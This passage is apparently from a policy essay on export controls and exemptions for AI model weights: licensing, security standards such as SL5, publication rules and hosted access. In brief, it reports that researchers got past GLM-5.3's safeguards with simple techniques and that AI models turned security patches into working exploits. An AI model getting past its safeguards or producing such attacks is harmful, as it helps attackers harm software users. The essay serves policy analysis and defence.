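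The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions but only four to six months behind on tests with public ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open model carried out attacks on three new simulated networks about as well as Mythos 5, one of the two models that the United States had placed under export controls by letter in June. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights just under five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

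A five-month delay can still be useful. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if people distrust open ones, but AISI and Epoch AI measured similar delays.

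The best closed models' lead over freely downloadable ones is so short that it leaves little time for licensing. Israeli marketing licences took 120 days on average in 2017. At that speed, a foreign company that applied for a copy of the best closed model might get an answer a month after an equally good model became free to download.

Some critics think the gap makes restrictions pointless. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* agrees with a warning from the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies, and reads it as an admission that nobody can keep AI's hacking abilities out of the wrong hands. The argument is strong for models already on sale but weaker for unreleased ones, which Raschka's comparison leaves out. Stealing an unreleased model could give a thief a lead of much more than three months.

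The gap could also widen, for example if China began to delay open releases. AISI tested only hacking, so its results don't show how soon open models would catch up at helping someone make a pathogen.

The evidence favours a control that expires. A government could require licences for a closed model's weights while the model is ahead of every open one on tests of particular dangerous abilities, and end the requirement when an open model catches up. The 2025 US rule instead compared models by training compute, so it could exempt a closed model that was more capable than any open one. Testing abilities directly would avoid this mistake, but officials would have to run the tests soon after each large open release.

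### Favoured countries, headquarters and offices abroad

Allies would gain most from a favoured-country list. It would let a Dutch hospital or a Japanese carmaker run a closed American model on its own machines and keep confidential data on site. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called the 2025 rule "a technocratic tour de force" but objected to the damage to allies and partners. After the June controls ended, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models. An ally in that position has good reason to want a copy that the US government can't switch off, but that lack of control also makes the copy risky.

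A country's courts and alliances are little guide to the security of a particular server room, and a country list by itself doesn't limit the number of copies. If 100 companies in the listed countries each held a copy, the chance of at least one theft in any given year would be 63 per cent under the assumed numbers. Taking a country off the list, as Japan did with South Korea, would stop new copies but leave the old ones in place.

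A government could fix an exemption based on a country list by approving individual sites within the listed countries and capping the number of copies of each model. The AUKUS exemption already works partly this way, since within Britain and Australia it covers only enrolled companies. Allies could also share a few well-guarded copies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which could run such sites.

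An exemption based on where a company is headquartered would let an American developer put a copy of its model weights in its own data centre abroad, and the US government could still punish the parent company for lapses there. But the data centre would have local staff and perhaps a local landlord, and a local court might order it to hand over the weights. A foreign company could also buy the developer after the copy had arrived.

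Reporting can deal with some of this. The November chip rule also relies on it, as Morrison Foerster notes. An inspector can count chips in a rack but can't be sure they have found every copy of a file. Reports on weights would therefore have to cover where each copy is, who can access it and when the company deleted it. A change of owner should end the exemption.

Transfers within one company are easier to justify, because the laboratory may need its foreign staff to make the model safer. An exemption for them could build on the return-and-delete rule in the EU's general authorisation EU007.

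The risk from a dishonest or careless employee grows with every office that holds a copy of the weights. The laboratory could reduce it by keeping the weights at one site and letting staff abroad work with them through a connection too slow to transfer the file. This would not protect the laboratory's methods, and a foreign rival that learned a better training method might not need the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these methods are spread across code, messages and people's memories, and that some can be passed on in a short conversation.

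### Named recipients and research

A named-party exemption lets officials examine each recipient, so it suits a small number of copies. The June 2026 list covered more than 100 American institutions, but they received only hosted access. If each had received a copy of the weights, the government would have had to vouch for the security of more than 100 server rooms.

Such a list can also become a way to reward friends. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) criticizes the administration's newer framework for AI models, which the government hasn't published. Outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, and a company can't try to meet criteria it hasn't seen. A better list would have public criteria, a way to apply and an expiry date for each name. The Commerce Department's July 2026 list for the United Arab Emirates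 comes closer to this.

The Wassenaar members wrote their 2017 exclusions for people who report and fix security flaws. A similar exclusion for weights would let a bank's security team or a university laboratory hold a closed model's weights for defensive work. But a report about one flaw loses most of its value to attackers once people install the fix, whereas weights stay useful for years and for many purposes. A researcher's promise to use the weights only for defence also wouldn't restrict anyone who stole them.

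Most defenders don't need the weights. The companies that found the 10,000 vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview used it through Anthropic's programme. Some researchers do need weights, for example to study a model's internal workings, and AISI says its transparency team does this kind of research. An exclusion for them could require that they work at the developer's site or a government institute. If it lets them keep a copy elsewhere, it should name the institution, set a deletion date and require the same security conditions as for a commercial copy.

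### Publication and the automatic licence

An exclusion for published weights permits more than any other design and benefits many people. AISI lists the benefits as private hosting, low running costs and the assurance that no provider can change or withdraw the model. Allied users who lost access to Fable 5 in June would have kept access to an open model.

That permanence is a problem when a model is dangerous. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the model had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. After a series of serious vulnerability disclosures that month, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks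 of AI models had started to materialise. Lambert's best guess was that defenders had also stepped up their work behind the scenes.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests two conditions that a government could attach to publication. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it. The company also offered hosted access on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. That left 11 days for outsiders to test the model while the company could still withhold the weights.

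Neither condition is enough in the form Moonshot used. Eleven days is a short time to test a large model. AISI found the published version comparable to Mythos 5 at carrying out whole attacks, even after Moonshot had reduced that ability. The reduction may have helped, since the original model might have done better, but people with the weights can try to train the ability back in.

An automatic licence like the one in China's draft could make the waiting period legally binding and still let nearly every release go ahead. The government could set a fixed period for testing, perhaps the 30 days in the US voluntary framework, after which the developer could publish unless officials had shown a specific danger.

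Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the US administration has exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review of frontier models. This seems backwards, because a developer can fix a hosted model after release but can't fix copies that other people hold. The exemption makes more sense while American open models are six months behind the leading models, since they may add little to what is already available. That reason would no longer apply if an American company published an open model that led the field.

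A licence for publication would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. For other kinds of speech, American courts have looked for clear criteria, short deadlines and quick judicial review. These safeguards would improve a licence for weights whatever the courts decide, since a slow, secret refusal could stay in force after the lead that justified it has gone.

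### Security conditions for whoever stores the weights

A government could also base the exemption on the security of the facility where the weights are stored. A company from any country not under an embargo could hold a copy if it met a security standard. A Polish company excluded by the 2025 US rule could then qualify by protecting the weights well enough.

The United States has already tried parts of this. In 2025 BIS promised AI models and large chip clusters to those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that data-centre companies in most countries could get more chips by meeting security standards and reporting rules. License Exception AIA applied the same idea to weights, but only for companies from favoured countries.

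The usual standard for weight security is the five-level scale, SL1 to SL5, in RAND's 2024 report. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company, the report identified 38 ways to attack weights and assessed which attackers could carry out each one. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national "sprint" to reach SL5.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for SL5. It assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to a billion dollars. The weights would stay in isolated "enclaves" where only approved code can run, and nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

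Like AIA, the draft limits how fast data can leave, which would protect the weights even if other defences failed. Kimi's compressed weights would take about three hours to transfer over an ordinary gigabit connection, but more than five months at 100 kilobytes a second. A company that needed to move weights faster would have to carry them on encrypted drives.

SL5 would not work as a condition for most exports in the near future. The task force behind the draft standard aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft also requires the whole network to be isolated from the outside world, so a copy of the weights on that network can support a laboratory's own research but can't be used to serve customers over the internet. A developer that wants to serve Brazilians from a copy in Brazil would need an exemption with a lower security standard.

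Foreign hosts create another problem because they have physical access to the machines. Ideally, a chip would decrypt the weights only inside itself, and the developer could withhold the keys if it lost trust in the host. Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips don't meet this standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some protections, and manufacturers don't design commercial products to resist physical attacks. A dishonest host with skilled engineers might therefore still get the weights.

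Staff vetting is another weak point, because the draft leaves open whether a private company can do it well enough without government help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that, at the highest security levels, companies will need support from their own country's intelligence services. A small country may have no agency able to provide this support, or only one that the US government doesn't trust. A security standard would then bring back some of the favouritism of a country list.

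A workable standard would require stricter security for more dangerous models. A government could apply established rules to models that open ones will probably match within months. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends the cybersecurity framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or a rough equivalent, as a baseline for unreleased weights. The strictest levels could cover unreleased models that are well ahead of the rest. Inspectors would need to visit without notice, because a yearly certificate can't show whether a developer meets the standard during the rest of the year.

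The same standard should apply domestically. An export control covers only copies that go abroad or to foreigners, while the developer's own data centres hold the original and probably its newest unreleased models. AIA had this gap, and a thief would target whichever copy was easier to steal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes requiring companies to tell the government how they protect their weights, with stricter rules as models improve. Most of this would need a domestic law, because an export agency has little authority over weights that aren't exported.

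### Should hosted access need an exemption too?

The Commerce Department's June letter treated hosted access as an export, and supporters of the Remote Access Security Act want the government to have clear power to license some kinds of remote use. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a growing view among officials that access to a powerful model may itself be a strategic transfer. This view has some merit, because a spy could get help with a cyberattack, or a rival laboratory could distill the model, without having the weights.

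But blocking hosted access may push people towards models that nobody can monitor. A foreign hacker who loses a Claude account can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and use it without any provider seeing what they do. A blanket control would also mostly affect ordinary users, as it did in June.

A general authorisation for hosted access would keep most of the benefits. It would let providers serve foreign customers without a licence if they identified business users, kept logs, watched for attempts to copy the model and closed accounts when officials gave a good reason. Reddie warns that such duties turn companies into gatekeepers, although their commercial interests may differ from the public's, so officials or independent auditors would have to check a sample of the providers' decisions.

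A government could still exclude particular countries. Harvard Law Review notes that US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, although the protection for "informational materials" that Legion LegalTech invoked may limit the use of such sanctions against AI models. Country-specific sanctions would at least not restrict users in other countries, such as the UK and Japan.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) objects to a choice between inaction and an 18-day worldwide shutdown. Hosted access allows smaller steps. In June, for example, the government could have ordered Anthropic to suspend accounts that used the Amazon researchers' technique and to block the technique while the company trained its new classifier.
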